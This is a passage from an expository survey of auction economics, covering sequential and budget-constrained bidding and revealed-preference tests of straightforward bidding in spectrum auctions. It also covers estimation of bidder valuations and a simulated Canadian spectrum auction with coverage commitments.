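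After the regulator cancelled the sale, RCA offered the leases at a fixed $13 million, and several firms that had bid more than that declined to buy. Milgrom and Weber find some confirmation in these refusals. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a firm that still valued a lease at $14 million would have gained by paying $13 million. The refusals suggest that the firms either hoped for a still lower price or had come to value the leases less.

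Ginsburgh (1998) also attributes the fall in wine prices to bidding strategy, finding that most bids at wine auctions come from absentees, whose strategies are not optimal. Other explanations don't require bidders to make mistakes. McAfee and Vincent show in *The Declining Price Anomaly* that risk-averse bidders may pay a premium in the first auction to avoid an uncertain price in the second. But their equilibrium requires that bidders become no more willing to accept a given gamble as they grow richer, which most economists think implausible.

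de Meza and Black (1992), in *Price differences between successive auctions are no anomaly*, point to a rule in the wine auctions that let the winner of the first lot buy further lots at the same price. This option makes the first lot worth more. Graddy and Ashenfelter object that a winner must use the option immediately, and that if it does, there is no fall in price to explain. Their objection seems incomplete, because the strongest losing bidder sets the price in an ascending auction. A loser who hoped to take several lots can push up the first price even when the winner takes only one.

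Prices can also fall because the items are not equally valuable. Bernhardt and Scoones study valuations that differ from item to item, and *Declining valuations in sequential auctions* (2004) assumes that each later item is worth less to every bidder. Another reason is that bidders may want several units. *Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions with No Overbidding* (2020) cites a proof by Gale and Stegeman that prices of identical items never rise with two such buyers who know each other's valuations. Prices can rise with three or more buyers, but *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions* (2019) finds that this is very rare in randomly generated examples.

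Wang's laboratory experiment removes several of these explanations. He sold three items in sequence to people who wanted one each and had independent valuations. There were no absentees and no differences between items, yet prices still fell, and revenue in the first two auctions was higher than the theory predicts. A straight line fitted to the bids almost matched the equilibrium, with people bidding about half their valuations in the first auction and two-thirds in the second. But many people bid their full valuations in the early auctions, as myopic bidders would, and many others bid zero. Risk aversion might explain some of the high bids, but hardly the zeros. The average bid can therefore resemble the equilibrium even when a large share of bidders don't follow it.

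### Draining a rival's budget

A bidder with a limited budget has a reason to bid less today, because money it spends now is unavailable later. It may also have a reason to bid more, so that its rival runs out of money first.

Suppose bidder A has a budget of 10 and bidder B has 8. Two identical items sell one after the other in first-price auctions. Each bidder wants first to win as many items as possible, and second to save money. If A lets B have the first item for 1, B has 7 left and A must pay 7 for the second. If A pushes the first price up to 4, B has only 4 left, and A pays 4. A breaks even at that price, since it would pay 4 for either item. B is willing to outbid A at 4, because if A won the first item, A would have 6 left and B would have to pay 6 for the second. The opportunity cost of winning therefore depends on the price, which the simple bidding rule leaves out.

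In *Sequential Auctions of Identical Items with Budget-Constrained Bidders*, Huang, Devanur and Malec (2012) solve this game for any number of items and two bidders who know each other's budgets. Each bidder wins a number of items roughly proportional to its budget, and one bidder wins all its items before the other wins any. Prices never rise from one auction to the next. The model has no risk aversion and no uncertainty about supply, so budgets alone can produce falling prices.

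The seller can respond by choosing the order of sale. In *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders*, Benoît and Krishna (1999) consider two objects, each worth the same amount to every bidder. They show that when the objects are sold in a sequence of ascending auctions, the seller always does best to offer the more valuable one first.

### What rivals and sellers learn from a bid

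A bid can change later payoffs even if it does not change who wins, because others may learn from it. If bidders are unsure what an item is worth, a high early bid may encourage rivals to bid more later, which is a reason to bid low. But Milgrom and Weber noticed that bidders also have a reason to bid high if the auctioneer announces no prices. A losing bidder then learns only that the winner bid more than it did, so a higher losing bid gives it more precise information. They concluded that their equilibrium for second-price auctions of this kind was in doubt.

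Announcing bids does not necessarily distort them. In Wang's model, the auctioneer reveals the two highest bids after each auction, so everyone can work out who is likely to win the next one. Wang finds an equilibrium in which the other bidders ignore what they have learned about the likely winner, so nobody has a reason to disguise a losing bid.

A seller who learns from bids gives bidders a clearer reason to bid below their value. Suppose an advertiser values each advertising slot at 10, has no serious rivals, and knows that tomorrow's reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, will be 80 per cent of today's highest bid. The advertiser will pay 8 tomorrow if it bids 10 today, but only 4 if it bids 5. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, show that basing a common reserve price on past bids can create this incentive and reduce the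 seller's revenue.

One proposal is to give each bidder a personal reserve price based only on other bidders' past bids. A bidder then cannot lower its own reserve by shading its bids, but it might overbid to raise its rivals' reserves and so exclude them. To prevent this, the seller offers the item only to the highest bidder and keeps it if that bidder fails to meet its reserve, so excluding a weaker rival achieves nothing. The scheme needs at least two bidders and works best when their valuations come from similar distributions. Otherwise, a bidder whose valuations are typically high may face a reserve that is too low.

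A seller can also use past prices to decide when to sell. *Strategic Bid-Shading and Sequential Auctioning with Learning from Past Prices* (Zeithammer) models a market where buyers who want one unit each come and go, and the seller offers another unit only when demand seems high enough. Buyers shade their bids if they expect another sale soon, so the seller has to account for their bidding strategy when inferring demand from past prices. Shading survives in equilibrium even though the seller skips some periods, but it eventually disappears if low profits threaten the market's existence, because buyers gain nothing by waiting for sales that will not happen. A model with a fixed selling schedule would not capture this limit on shading.

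### Bids that change later quality scores

Search advertising links auctions in another way, because many platforms rank advertisers by their bids multiplied by a quality score. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2026) studies an Asian app store where the score estimates how often people install an app after seeing its ad. The winner pays only for installs, and the price of each is the lowest bid that would still have won, given the scores.

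The app store updates an advertiser's score only when that advertiser wins. An advertiser whose score is too low has a reason to bid above its valuation, since winning will probably raise the score. An advertiser with an inflated score has the opposite incentive. Every new advertisement starts with an average score of 0.1, although the median newcomer's true installation rate is only 0.0013. Rashid and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is optimal if advertisers place no weight on the future and today's bid does not affect today's score. Their proof does not apply to advertisers who care about the future.

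An established advertiser might also lose on purpose to bring down a newcomer's score. Suppose it values an install at 5 and has a score of 0.02, while a newcomer bids 0.6 with a score of 0.1. If we ignore the random variation that the app store adds to scores, the established advertiser wins and pays 0.6 × 0.1/0.02 = 3 per install. If it lets the newcomer win 90 times and nobody installs the newcomer's app, the newcomer's score falls to 0.01 and the price falls to 0.3. The established advertiser would then need about 67 auctions at the lower price to recover the profit it gave up. In the data, a strong new bidder reaches the top of the ranking roughly once every 70 auctions, so the lower price probably would not last long enough.

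Rashid and colleagues estimate that established advertisers place no weight on the future in 93.6 per cent of cases. In their simulations, very patient advertisers lower the app store's revenue by only about 9 per cent, even with the highest starting score considered. This small difference is reassuring for anyone modelling these auctions with myopic bidders, but it makes the 93.6 per cent harder to interpret, because patient and myopic advertisers will often make the same bid if manipulation is rarely profitable.

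## Checking bid records for signs of foresight

Before assuming that bidders are myopic, a modeller can check the assumption against their bids. In a multi-round auction, the modeller can test whether a straightforward bidder with some fixed set of valuations would have made all the recorded bids. In a series of auctions, the modeller can test whether bidders offer less when another suitable item is about to go on sale. Neither test is conclusive. A manipulative bidder can pass the first test, an honest bidder can fail it, and a bidder who ignores upcoming sales may still have some foresight.

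### The consistency condition

Suppose a bidder asks for licence A when A costs 10 and B costs 50. If it bids straightforwardly, B is worth at most 40 more to it than A. In the next round A costs 30 and B costs 80, and the bidder switches to B, so B must be worth at least 50 more than A. No fixed valuations meet both conditions. *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions* (Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff, 2017) gives this example and tests bids from laboratory and government auctions in the same way.

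To state the condition generally, let x₁ and x₂ be the bundles a bidder chose in two rounds, and p₁ and p₂ the prices in those rounds. Straightforward bidding requires

v(x₁) − p₁·x₁ ≥ v(x₂) − p₁·x₂ and v(x₂) − p₂·x₂ ≥ v(x₁) − p₂·x₁.

When we add the two inequalities, the valuations cancel:

p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₂ + p₂·x₁.

The bundles chosen in two rounds must cost no more in total than they would if swapped between the rounds. The example fails this condition, because the chosen bundles cost 10 + 80 = 90 and would have cost 50 + 30 = 80 if swapped. With more rounds, the condition must hold for every way of reassigning the chosen bundles among the rounds. Some fixed set of valuations fits the bids if and only if they always meet this condition.

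Consumer theory uses a weaker condition, because a shopper's budget may change between purchases. The example satisfies it, since the bidder might have had only 40 to spend in the first round and 80 in the second. Auction theory usually assumes that bidders can afford any bundle that is worth its price to them, so Kroemer and colleagues apply the stricter condition.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how far a set of bids is from being consistent. It is the largest number e, up to 1, for which all the inequalities hold when the cost of every chosen bundle is multiplied by e. In the example, 90e can be at most 80, so the index is 0.89. An index of 1 means that the bids are consistent.

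The index has two weaknesses as a measure of straightforward bidding. It compares inconsistencies with spending, not with profit, so an index of 0.99 on bundles costing $1 billion can mean an inconsistency of about $10 million. Some bidders also have little chance to fail the test. A bidder who asks for the same bundle in every round always scores 1. So does a bidder who is interested in only one product and never asks for more of it as the price rises. Activity rules normally prevent such increases.

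### Consistent bids that do not match true valuations

Laboratory auctions provide a better test because the experimenter assigns the valuations. Kroemer and colleagues used data from 16 combinatorial clock auctions with four bidders each. The auctions offered 24 blocks in four frequency bands, and a bidder could make final sealed bids on up to 2,400 packages. Kroemer and colleagues also calculated the index for the seven bidders in Britain's 2013 spectrum auction, whose true valuations are unknown.

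| Median Afriat index | Laboratory, 64 bidders | Britain 2013, 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Clock bids only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Clock bids and final sealed bids | 0.938 | 0.811 |
| Clock bids and true valuations | 0.816 | Unknown |

An analyst who had only the clock bids, and not the true valuations, would have wrongly concluded that the typical laboratory bidder was straightforward.

Another example by Kroemer and colleagues shows how this can happen. A bidder values three packages at 100 each: two units each of A and B, two of A and one of B, and one of each. It should always ask for the smallest package, which is the cheapest. Instead it asks for the largest when both products cost 10, the middle one when both cost 20, and the smallest when A costs 30 and B costs 20. Its first two choices each give a payoff 20 below the best available. But its bids are consistent with those of a straightforward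 bidder who values the packages at 85, 75 and 55, so its index is 1. An analyst who inferred valuations from these bids would get plausible but incorrect values.

The laboratory results do not show why people departed from straightforward bidding. They may have been looking ahead or making mistakes, or the activity rule may have prevented some of them from asking for the bundle they wanted.

The departures from straightforward bidding reduced both total value and revenue, because the activity rule also caps a bidder's final bids according to its clock bids. For 57.2 per cent of the final bids in the laboratory, the cap was below the bidder's valuation of the package, so the bidder could not bid truthfully. Kroemer and colleagues then simulated the auctions with people's actual clock bids and final bids on every package that were as truthful as the caps allowed. The simulated auctions achieved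 95 per cent of the highest possible total value, and revenue was 71.4 per cent of that maximum. When the clock bids were straightforward too, the figures were 100 and 75.7 per cent.

The real laboratory auctions did even worse, achieving 89.3 per cent of the possible value. People made only 8.3 final bids each on average, and the auctioneer treats a package without a bid as worthless to the bidder.

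### What final bids add to the test

Final bids can by themselves cause a fall like the one in the British median, from 0.995 to 0.811, so the fall is not necessarily further evidence against straightforward bidding in the clock stage. Suppose A costs 100 and B costs 50, and a bidder asks for three units of B. When B's price rises to 100, the bidder asks for one A and two Bs, which is consistent with its first choice. If it then submits the amounts it has already offered, 150 and 300, as its final bids, they imply that the second package is worth 150 more than the first, while its choice in the first round implies a difference of at most 50.

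A bidder can therefore be straightforward throughout the clock stage and still get a low combined index because it does not raise its final bids to its valuations. Telefónica offered very little for anything beyond what it won, and its index fell from 1 to 0.467 when its final bids were included. Its low index may reflect its final bids more than its clock bids.

Kroemer and colleagues describe the combined British figure as an upper bound on the index that true valuations would give. That seems wrong, because true valuations might fit the clock bids better than the final bids did. Only the index calculated from the clock bids alone is a safe upper bound, since adding true valuations to those bids can create contradictions but can't remove any.

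That upper bound is not very informative for some of the British bidders. Two of the three with a perfect clock index, HKT and MLL, bid only on unpaired spectrum in the 2.6 GHz band, so they had little opportunity to be inconsistent. Everything Everywhere, a large mobile operator that bid on several kinds of spectrum, had the lowest clock index, 0.811.

### Conflicting results from Canada

Kroemer and colleagues found lower scores in Canada's 2014 auction of 700 MHz spectrum and concluded that bidders departed substantially from straightforward bidding. The regulator had published the bids but not the clock prices, so Kroemer and colleagues reconstructed the prices from the bids. *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* (2017), an analysis on a personal website, reports much higher scores for the same auction.

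| Index for clock bids, Canada 2014 | Kroemer and colleagues | *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | 0.871 | 0.930 |
| Rogers | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Telus | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| Videotron | 0.728 | 0.879 |
| SaskTel | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| Median of all ten bidders | 0.872 | 0.997 |

One set of figures suggests widespread inconsistency, while the other suggests that the typical bidder was almost perfectly consistent. The reconstructed prices may explain part of the gap, although Kroemer and colleagues say that other plausible price paths gave them indices of similar size. The two calculations may also use different conditions. The website describes an index below 1 as a sign of intransitive preferences, which suggests that its calculation uses the weaker condition from consumer theory. That condition never gives a lower score than the stronger one.

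The two calculations agree more closely on which bidders were inconsistent. Videotron and the regional operator Bragg score poorly in both, and Rogers scores well. The three national carriers also score much lower in both when final bids are included. For Canada's 2015 auction of 2500 MHz spectrum, the website reports a perfect clock index for eight of the eleven bidders.

Beltrán (2016) also applied revealed preference to Canadian spectrum auctions and, according to Jalili Shani and colleagues, found that bidders often deviated from straightforward bidding. Anyone repeating such a test should use the original bids. Jalili Shani and colleagues smooth the bids from Canada's 2023 auction before estimating valuations, which removes many of the reversals that a consistency test is meant to find.

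### What an inconsistent bidder might be doing

Several kinds of bidder could have asked for A at prices of 10 and 50, then for B at 30 and 80, as in the earlier example.

A forward-looking bidder that values A at 50 and B at 120 might ask for A in the first round to hide its interest in B or to keep B's price down. Kroemer and colleagues suspect similar behaviour in Canada, where some small local operators bid on competitive licences outside their own territory, possibly to park their eligibility while keeping prices low at home. They also suggest that Bell and Telus used their bids to agree on packages that did not overlap.

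A myopic bidder could make the same two bids if its valuations changed. Suppose it values A at 50 and B at 80 in the first round, and prefers A at that round's prices. It then sees strong demand for B, decides B is worth 120, and switches to B. This bidder bids straightforwardly in every round, given what it believes at the time. A bidding team that miscalculated in one round could also leave the same record.

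A fixed budget cannot explain this reversal, because a bidder that can pay 80 for B in the second round could have paid 50 in the first. A fixed budget can explain other reversals, though. Suppose a bidder values A at 50 and B at 100 but can spend only 60. It bids for B when A costs 10 and B costs 50. When A costs 40 and B costs 65, it still prefers B but can't afford it, so it bids for A. Its index is 0.83, even though the bidder chose the best bundle within its budget in both rounds. Janssen and Karamychev consider budget constraints important in real telecom auctions, so a low index is weak evidence of foresight unless the analyst can rule them out. One way to do so is to look for cases where the bidder turned down a bundle and later bid for it at a higher price.

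A high index is weak evidence of myopia too, because bidders who strategically reduce their demand still pass the consistency test. *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* also cites two theoretical papers, one by Janssen and Karamychev and one by Janssen and Kasberger, which show that bidders who deliberately raise rivals' payments can also pass the test in equilibrium. The models in those papers leave out some features of the Canadian auctions, including their many bidders and distinct products.

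### Do eBay bids respond to upcoming sales?

Foresight can be detected more directly across a series of auctions, because only a forward-looking buyer should bid less when another suitable item is coming up. *Forward-looking bidding in online auctions* (Zeithammer, 2005) tests this prediction on eBay, where buyers can see what will be sold over the next few days.

In his example, a buyer values a DVD of *Gladiator* at $20. If another copy is about to go on sale, and the buyer expects a payoff of, say, $3 from bidding on it, the buyer should offer $17 for the current copy. If the next few auctions are all for other films, the buyer should offer closer to $20.

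Zeithammer compares three levels of buyer attention. Some buyers might ignore the listings and shade their bids by a constant amount, knowing only that more copies of the item turn up from time to time. Others might notice how many auctions are ending soon, without checking what is for sale. At the time, eBay made this easy by highlighting auctions in red during their last hour. The most attentive buyers would check whether any upcoming auction is for the item they want, and shade more if one is.

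To tell these buyers apart, Zeithammer needs to know which items each one wants. He assumes that anyone who bids on a particular film or model wants one copy and doesn't care which. He can then classify the auctions that follow each bid as relevant or irrelevant to that bidder, and check whether bids vary with the type and timing of the next items.

He ran the test on data for MP3 players and data for DVDs. In both, he rejected the two simpler accounts in favour of one in which buyers consider the specific items coming up. This is good evidence against myopia, at least for mass-produced goods whose next sale is visible on the same website. Buyers of wine or fishing rights often know much less about what will come up next.

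Random mistakes are less of a problem for this test than for the consistency test, because they should not vary with the next item on the list. Changes in demand are a bigger concern. If people lose interest in a film, more owners may sell their copies while buyers offer less, so bids would be low when many copies were coming up. Zeithammer assumes that only foresight links short-term variation in the listings to bids.

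His model also assumes that buyers ignore past prices. If buyers do follow them, a week with many copies for sale could lower recent prices, and buyers who copied those prices would bid less without looking ahead. Buyers might also revise their valuations after seeing many copies listed, though this is more likely for collectibles than for the goods he studied. Budget limits are harder to separate from foresight, because saving money for a later auction is itself a forward-looking decision.

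Bids that didn't respond to the listings would not have proved that buyers were myopic. Buyers who always shade by the same amount look ahead, but their bids don't vary with the listings. To detect constant shading, an analyst needs to know the buyers' valuations.

### Shading in laboratory auctions

Neugebauer and Pezanis-Christou (2007), in *Bidding behavior at sequential first-price auctions with(out) supply uncertainty*, knew the bidders' valuations. They sold items one after another in first-price auctions to people who wanted one item each. Bidders knew how many items were for sale in some sessions but not in others.

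In the earlier example with two items and three bidders, suppose the auctions are first-price and valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, forward-looking bidders bid a third of their valuations in the first auction and half in the second. A myopic bidder treats the first auction as if it were the only one, so with two rivals it bids two-thirds of its valuation. In the second auction, with one rival left, it also bids half. Myopia therefore shows up in the bids as overbidding in the first auction but not in the last.

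Neugebauer and Pezanis-Christou found this pattern, with substantial overbidding in every auction except the last. *Bidding at Sequential First-Price Auctions with(out) Supply Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports that bids in the last auction fitted the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders. This makes risk aversion a less convincing explanation, because risk-averse bidders should also overbid in the last auction.

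But the bidders did show some foresight. In the example, equilibrium bids rise from a third to half of a bidder's valuation, whereas myopic bids fall from two-thirds to half. Neugebauer and Pezanis-Christou report that most changes in bids from one auction to the next went in the direction equilibrium theory predicts, although bids did not move steadily when the number of items was known.

Behaviour also changed significantly when the number of items was uncertain, which is hard to explain if people considered only the current auction. If the second auction in the example has a 50 per cent chance of taking place, a forward-looking bidder should raise its first bid from a third to half of its valuation. A myopic bidder would still bid two-thirds. The experiment therefore suggests that people took later auctions into account but did not shade their bids enough.

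Insufficient shading could mean that people underestimated the value of later auctions, or that they understood their value but made mistakes in a harder calculation. Accurate bids in the last auction don't show which explanation is right, because that auction requires no forecast of later payoffs. Averages can also mislead, as in Wang's experiment, where they hid very different kinds of bidder.

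A test based on a bidder's first few auctions may find myopia that would soon have worn off with experience. In an experiment that Burns published in 1985, prices fell from one auction to the next when the bidders were professional wool traders. When the bidders were students, they learned how the market worked, and the falls disappeared after the early periods.

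## Recovering valuations when bidders are assumed myopic

An analyst who assumes myopia can work backwards from bids to valuations. In a single first-price auction, the analyst undoes each bidder's shading. In a clock auction, the analyst finds valuations that make each recorded bid the best choice at that round's prices. The first method has worked fairly well on laboratory auctions with known valuations. The second closely reproduces two Canadian spectrum auctions, but the close fit is weak evidence that the bidders were myopic.

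### Undoing the shading in a first-price auction

Suppose n bidders draw their valuations independently from the same distribution. Let G(b) be the probability that any one rival bids below b, and g(b) the density of that rival's bids, the rate at which G(b) rises with b. A bid of b beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so a bidder with valuation v expects a payoff of

(v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

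If the bidder raises its bid by a small amount, it pays more whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. In return, it sometimes wins an auction it would have lost, and gains v − b. The chance of this, per dollar of increase, is (n − 1)G(b)ⁿ⁻²g(b). At the best bid, the gain and the loss are equal:

(v − b) × (n − 1)G(b)ⁿ⁻²g(b) = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

Solving for v gives

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1)g(b)).

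Everything on the right-hand side can be estimated from past bids. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* that bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution of valuations without assuming a particular shape for it.

For example, suppose three firms compete in each of many similar auctions. Of the recorded bids, 60 per cent are below $12 and 8 per cent are between $11 and $13, so the density around $12 is about 0.04 per dollar. The recovered valuation for a firm that bid $12 is then 12 + 0.6/(2 × 0.04) = $19.50. If the same bids had come from auctions with six firms, the recovered valuation would be 12 + 0.6/(5 × 0.04) = $15, because firms bid closer to their valuations when they face more rivals. An analyst who miscounts the bidders will therefore get the valuations wrong.

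With this method, the analyst never has to solve for an equilibrium. As Athey and Haile explain, in equilibrium each bidder responds optimally to the bids it faces, and those bids are in the records. Even records that contain only winning bids can be enough. If 21.6 per cent of winning bids in three-bidder auctions are below $12, then 60 per cent of all bids must be, since 0.6³ = 0.216.

The formula assumes that each bidder knows its own valuation. Bids alone aren't enough to test this assumption. Athey and Haile show that if bidders instead hold different information about what an item is worth to all of them, the same bids could have come from bidders who each knew their own valuation.

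The formula also assumes that bidders are myopic, because it treats v − b as all a bidder gains by winning. The fish processor described earlier gives up 3 tomorrow by filling its freezer today. It therefore bids like a myopic firm whose valuation is 3 lower, and the formula gives a valuation that is 3 too low.

### Checking recovered valuations in the laboratory

Many economists doubt that real bidders respond to their rivals as well as the formula requires. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, tested this using an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin, in which the researchers knew the true valuations. Eighteen MBA students bid in three groups of six. In each round, every student received a random valuation between $0 and $30 and submitted separate bids for an auction with three bidders and one with six.

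Bajari and Hortacsu estimated the valuations from the bids alone, using four models of behaviour. In the first, the students play the equilibrium behind the formula and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. In the second, they also play an equilibrium but are risk-averse, so they bid more to reduce the chance of losing. In the third, a learning model, they predict their rivals' bids from those they have already seen. In the fourth, a quantal response model, they make random mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it lowers their average payoff.

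The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true shares of valuations below a given level. The risk-neutral model appears twice because Bajari and Hortacsu also estimated a version in which each student has a different distribution of bids.

| Model | Error with 3 bidders | Error with 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, identical bidders | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Risk-neutral, different bidders | 3.1 | 5.3 |
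| Risk-averse | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Learning | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Quantal response | 11.8 | 10.5 |

The standard formula did badly with three bidders because students bid more than it assumes. When valuations are spread evenly, a risk-neutral bidder with two rivals should bid two-thirds of its valuation, so the formula adds half to every bid. The students bid roughly 81 per cent of their valuations, so the formula gives about 1.5 × 0.81 = 1.22 times the true valuation. It estimated many valuations at between $30 and $40, although none was above $30. The error is smaller with six bidders because bidders facing more competition shade their bids less, which leaves the formula less to correct. It adds only a fifth, and students bid roughly 87 per cent of their valuations, so the recovered valuations are about 4 per cent too high.

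The less rational models did no better overall. The quantal response model did poorly with low bids in particular. A student with a low valuation almost never wins against five rivals, so nearly any low bid gives the same expected payoff, and under this model the student's choice of bid provides little information about the valuation.

The risk-averse model had the smallest errors, but Bajari and Hortacsu could not reliably estimate risk aversion from the bids. Their estimates for individual students were often implausibly high, so they set it at 0.5 for everyone, a typical figure from earlier experiments. Analysts of real auctions usually have no such figure, so Bajari and Hortacsu preferred the risk-neutral model with different bidders.

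That model's success with three bidders is suspicious, though. The model should still add about half to most bids, because moderate differences in how much students shade have little effect on the formula. According to the paper's regressions, it added only about a quarter, which is close to the correct amount for six bidders. The estimator may have counted all five other students in the group as rivals, when only two were.

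In the published version of the study, *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005) instead found that the risk-averse model gave reasonable valuations. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, supported this with another experiment, in which some bidders tended to have higher valuations than others. Students bid in two kinds of auction while most of their valuations stayed the same, so risk aversion could be estimated separately from valuations. Assuming risk neutrality tended to inflate the recovered valuations. With more advanced models of risk aversion, a statistical test could not distinguish the recovered distributions from the true ones.

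These experiments are encouraging for anyone studying isolated first-price auctions in which bidders know their valuations. They do not test myopia, because winning one auction did not affect a student's prospects in the next.

### Working backwards from clock bids

In a clock auction, each bid gives the analyst only a set of inequalities on the bidder's valuations. If a straightforward bidder asks for a bundle, the bundle must be worth at least its price, and no other available bundle can offer a higher payoff. Jalili Shani and colleagues use such inequalities to estimate valuations from Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz spectrum, in which 20 bidders won 4,099 licences.

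One approach assumes that every bidder is myopic and bids straightforwardly. Each bidder's possible bundles are limited to combinations of products it bid on, in quantities it asked for at some point. Listing every bundle would be impossible with well over a hundred areas for sale. The justification for this restriction is laboratory evidence that bidders choose a small set of packages before the auction starts.

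A bundle's value consists of the value of its base and the value of any blocks beyond the base. The base contains the same products as the bundle, but only the smallest number of blocks of each that the bidder ever requested. Each base has its own value, so the model can allow products to be worth more together than apart. Beyond the base, each extra block of a product is worth no more than the previous extra block.

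Before estimating anything, Jalili Shani and colleagues smooth the bids so that nobody reduces its demand for a product and later increases it. They then solve a linear program for each bidder, which means that a computer minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. If x is the bundle the bidder chose in some round, p is that round's prices and y is another bundle it could have chosen, the main constraints are

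v(x) − p·x ≥ 0 and v(x) − p·x ≥ v(y) − p·y − S.

The last inequality is a revealed-preference constraint, requiring the chosen bundle x to be at least as good a deal as the alternative y. It applies only if the bidder had enough eligibility points to ask for y, since otherwise its choice of x is not evidence about y. Each comparison has its own nonnegative slack variable S, the number of dollars by which the bidder may violate the constraint. The program chooses valuations that minimise the sum of all the slacks and base values.

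Slack is necessary because no valuations can explain some bids. In the previous section, a bidder asked for A when A cost 10 and B cost 50, and then for B when A cost 30 and B cost 80. Those bids require a total slack of 10. Total slack measures inconsistency in dollars, whereas Afriat's index measures it relative to spending.

### A bidder over two rounds

Suppose one block of A and one of B are for sale. In round 1, A costs 10 and B costs 6, and a bidder asks for both. In round 2, A costs 12 and B costs 9, and it asks for A alone. If it is straightforward, its bids imply four things:

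- The pair is worth at least 16, its price in round 1.
- A is worth at least 12, its price in round 2.
- The pair is worth at least 6 more than A, since the bidder was willing to add B at a price of 6.
- The pair is worth at most 9 more than A, since the bidder dropped B at a price of 9.

The smallest valuations that satisfy all four conditions are 12 for A and 18 for the pair. But a bidder who valued A at 20 and the pair at 28 would have made the same bids.

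This is why Jalili Shani and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds. A bidder with the recovered valuations gives up B once its price passes 6 and A once its price passes 12. The real bidder would continue to 8 for B and 20 for A. If this bidder is the last to compete with the eventual winner, the simulated final price is too low.

The estimates are not strict lower bounds, however. The sum that the program minimises leaves out the values of extra blocks, so those values need not be the lowest the constraints allow. The program can also allow some slack instead of raising a base value. In the example, valuing the pair at 16 with a slack of 2 gives the same total, 30, as valuing it at 18 with no slack. If the bidder had asked for the pair at round 1 prices in several rounds, 18 would give the lower total, because each round would add its own slack.

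Another approach is to find upper bounds as well, so that an analyst can check whether a conclusion holds across the whole range of possible valuations. For ordinary ascending auctions, Haile and Tamer assumed only that bidders never bid above their valuations and never let a rival win at a price they were willing to beat. Athey and Haile report that these weak assumptions gave fairly precise results for US timber auctions. The government's minimum prices were probably well below the best level, but raising them would have had little effect on expected revenue.

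### How closely the simulated auctions match the real ones

Jalili Shani and colleagues used their recovered valuations to simulate a clock auction in which every bidder bids straightforwardly within its remaining eligibility. They also estimated new valuations from Canada's 2021 auction of 3500 MHz spectrum and simulated that auction the same way.

| | 3800 MHz, actual | 3800 MHz, simulated | 3500 MHz, actual | 3500 MHz, simulated |
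|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (Canadian dollars) | 2.03 billion | 1.90 billion | 8.83 billion | 7.92 billion |
| Rounds | 64 | 52 | 74 | 54 |
| Main bidders whose final bundle matches exactly | – | 4 of 5 | – | 4 of 5 |

Simulated revenue is 6 per cent below actual revenue for the 3800 MHz auction and 10 per cent below for the 3500 MHz auction. The simulated allocations almost match the real ones. In the 3800 MHz simulation, only Telus's final bundle differs, typically by about a quarter of a block per product, and bidders win 4,088 blocks instead of the actual 4,099. Many products end at exactly their real price, while others end lower.

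Official figures for the length of these auctions are higher. The Government of Canada's *3800 MHz auction* (2023) lists 98 rounds, not 64. The difference probably comes from a later stage in which bidders compete for specific frequencies. Winners pay an additional price in this stage, according to *How spectrum auctions work*, a guide by ISED, the government department that runs the auctions, so it would also add to revenue. It is harder to explain why Jalili Shani and colleagues count 14,066 blocks sold in the 3500 MHz auction, whereas ISED (2021) lists 1,495 licences won.

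Low valuations would make the simulated auctions end sooner and at lower prices, as in the two-round example. Strategic bidding could also explain part of the gap. The real bidders changed their demand abruptly in places where the simulated ones did not, and Jalili Shani and colleagues think these jumps were probably strategic. The revenue shortfall alone is not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

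### Paying for rural coverage with lower prices

Jalili Shani and colleagues built the model to study what would happen if bidders could promise faster network construction in return for lower prices. Canadian licence holders must serve a certain share of the population in each area by set deadlines. In the proposed auction, every licence comes in low, medium and high versions. A bidder that chooses the high version must meet the usual twenty-year coverage target within five years.

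The versions share the same supply, but their prices rise under different conditions, so stronger commitments become relatively cheaper as the auction continues. The price of the high version rises only if demand for that version alone exceeds supply, the price of the medium version rises if demand for the medium and high versions together does, and the price of the low version rises if total demand does. Suppose three blocks are for sale and bidders ask for one high, one medium and two low. Total demand is four, so only the low price rises.

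To estimate the cost of each commitment, Jalili Shani and colleagues counted each firm's existing towers and assumed a firm needs one tower for every 20,000 people. They adapted tower and fibre costs from a US government catalogue. The simulations covered five firms (Bell, Telus, Rogers, Vidéotron and Bragg) under four sets of cost assumptions.

In each of the four simulations, about a fifth of licences went to bidders making medium or high commitments, and 3.3 million more people gained coverage within five years. Revenue was between $1.21 billion and $1.24 billion, about 16 per cent below the $1.46 billion raised in a simulated standard auction with the same five firms. The real auction had more bidders and raised more money than the simulated one. Jalili Shani and colleagues expect that adding the missing bidders would make strong commitments more attractive.

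The results suggest that the policy would be expensive. Firms would spend an average of $152 million more on construction, and the government would lose between $218 million and $255 million in revenue. Jalili Shani and colleagues write that the revenue loss would be smaller than the additional construction costs, but their figures show that it would be larger. The gain in coverage may still justify the expense.

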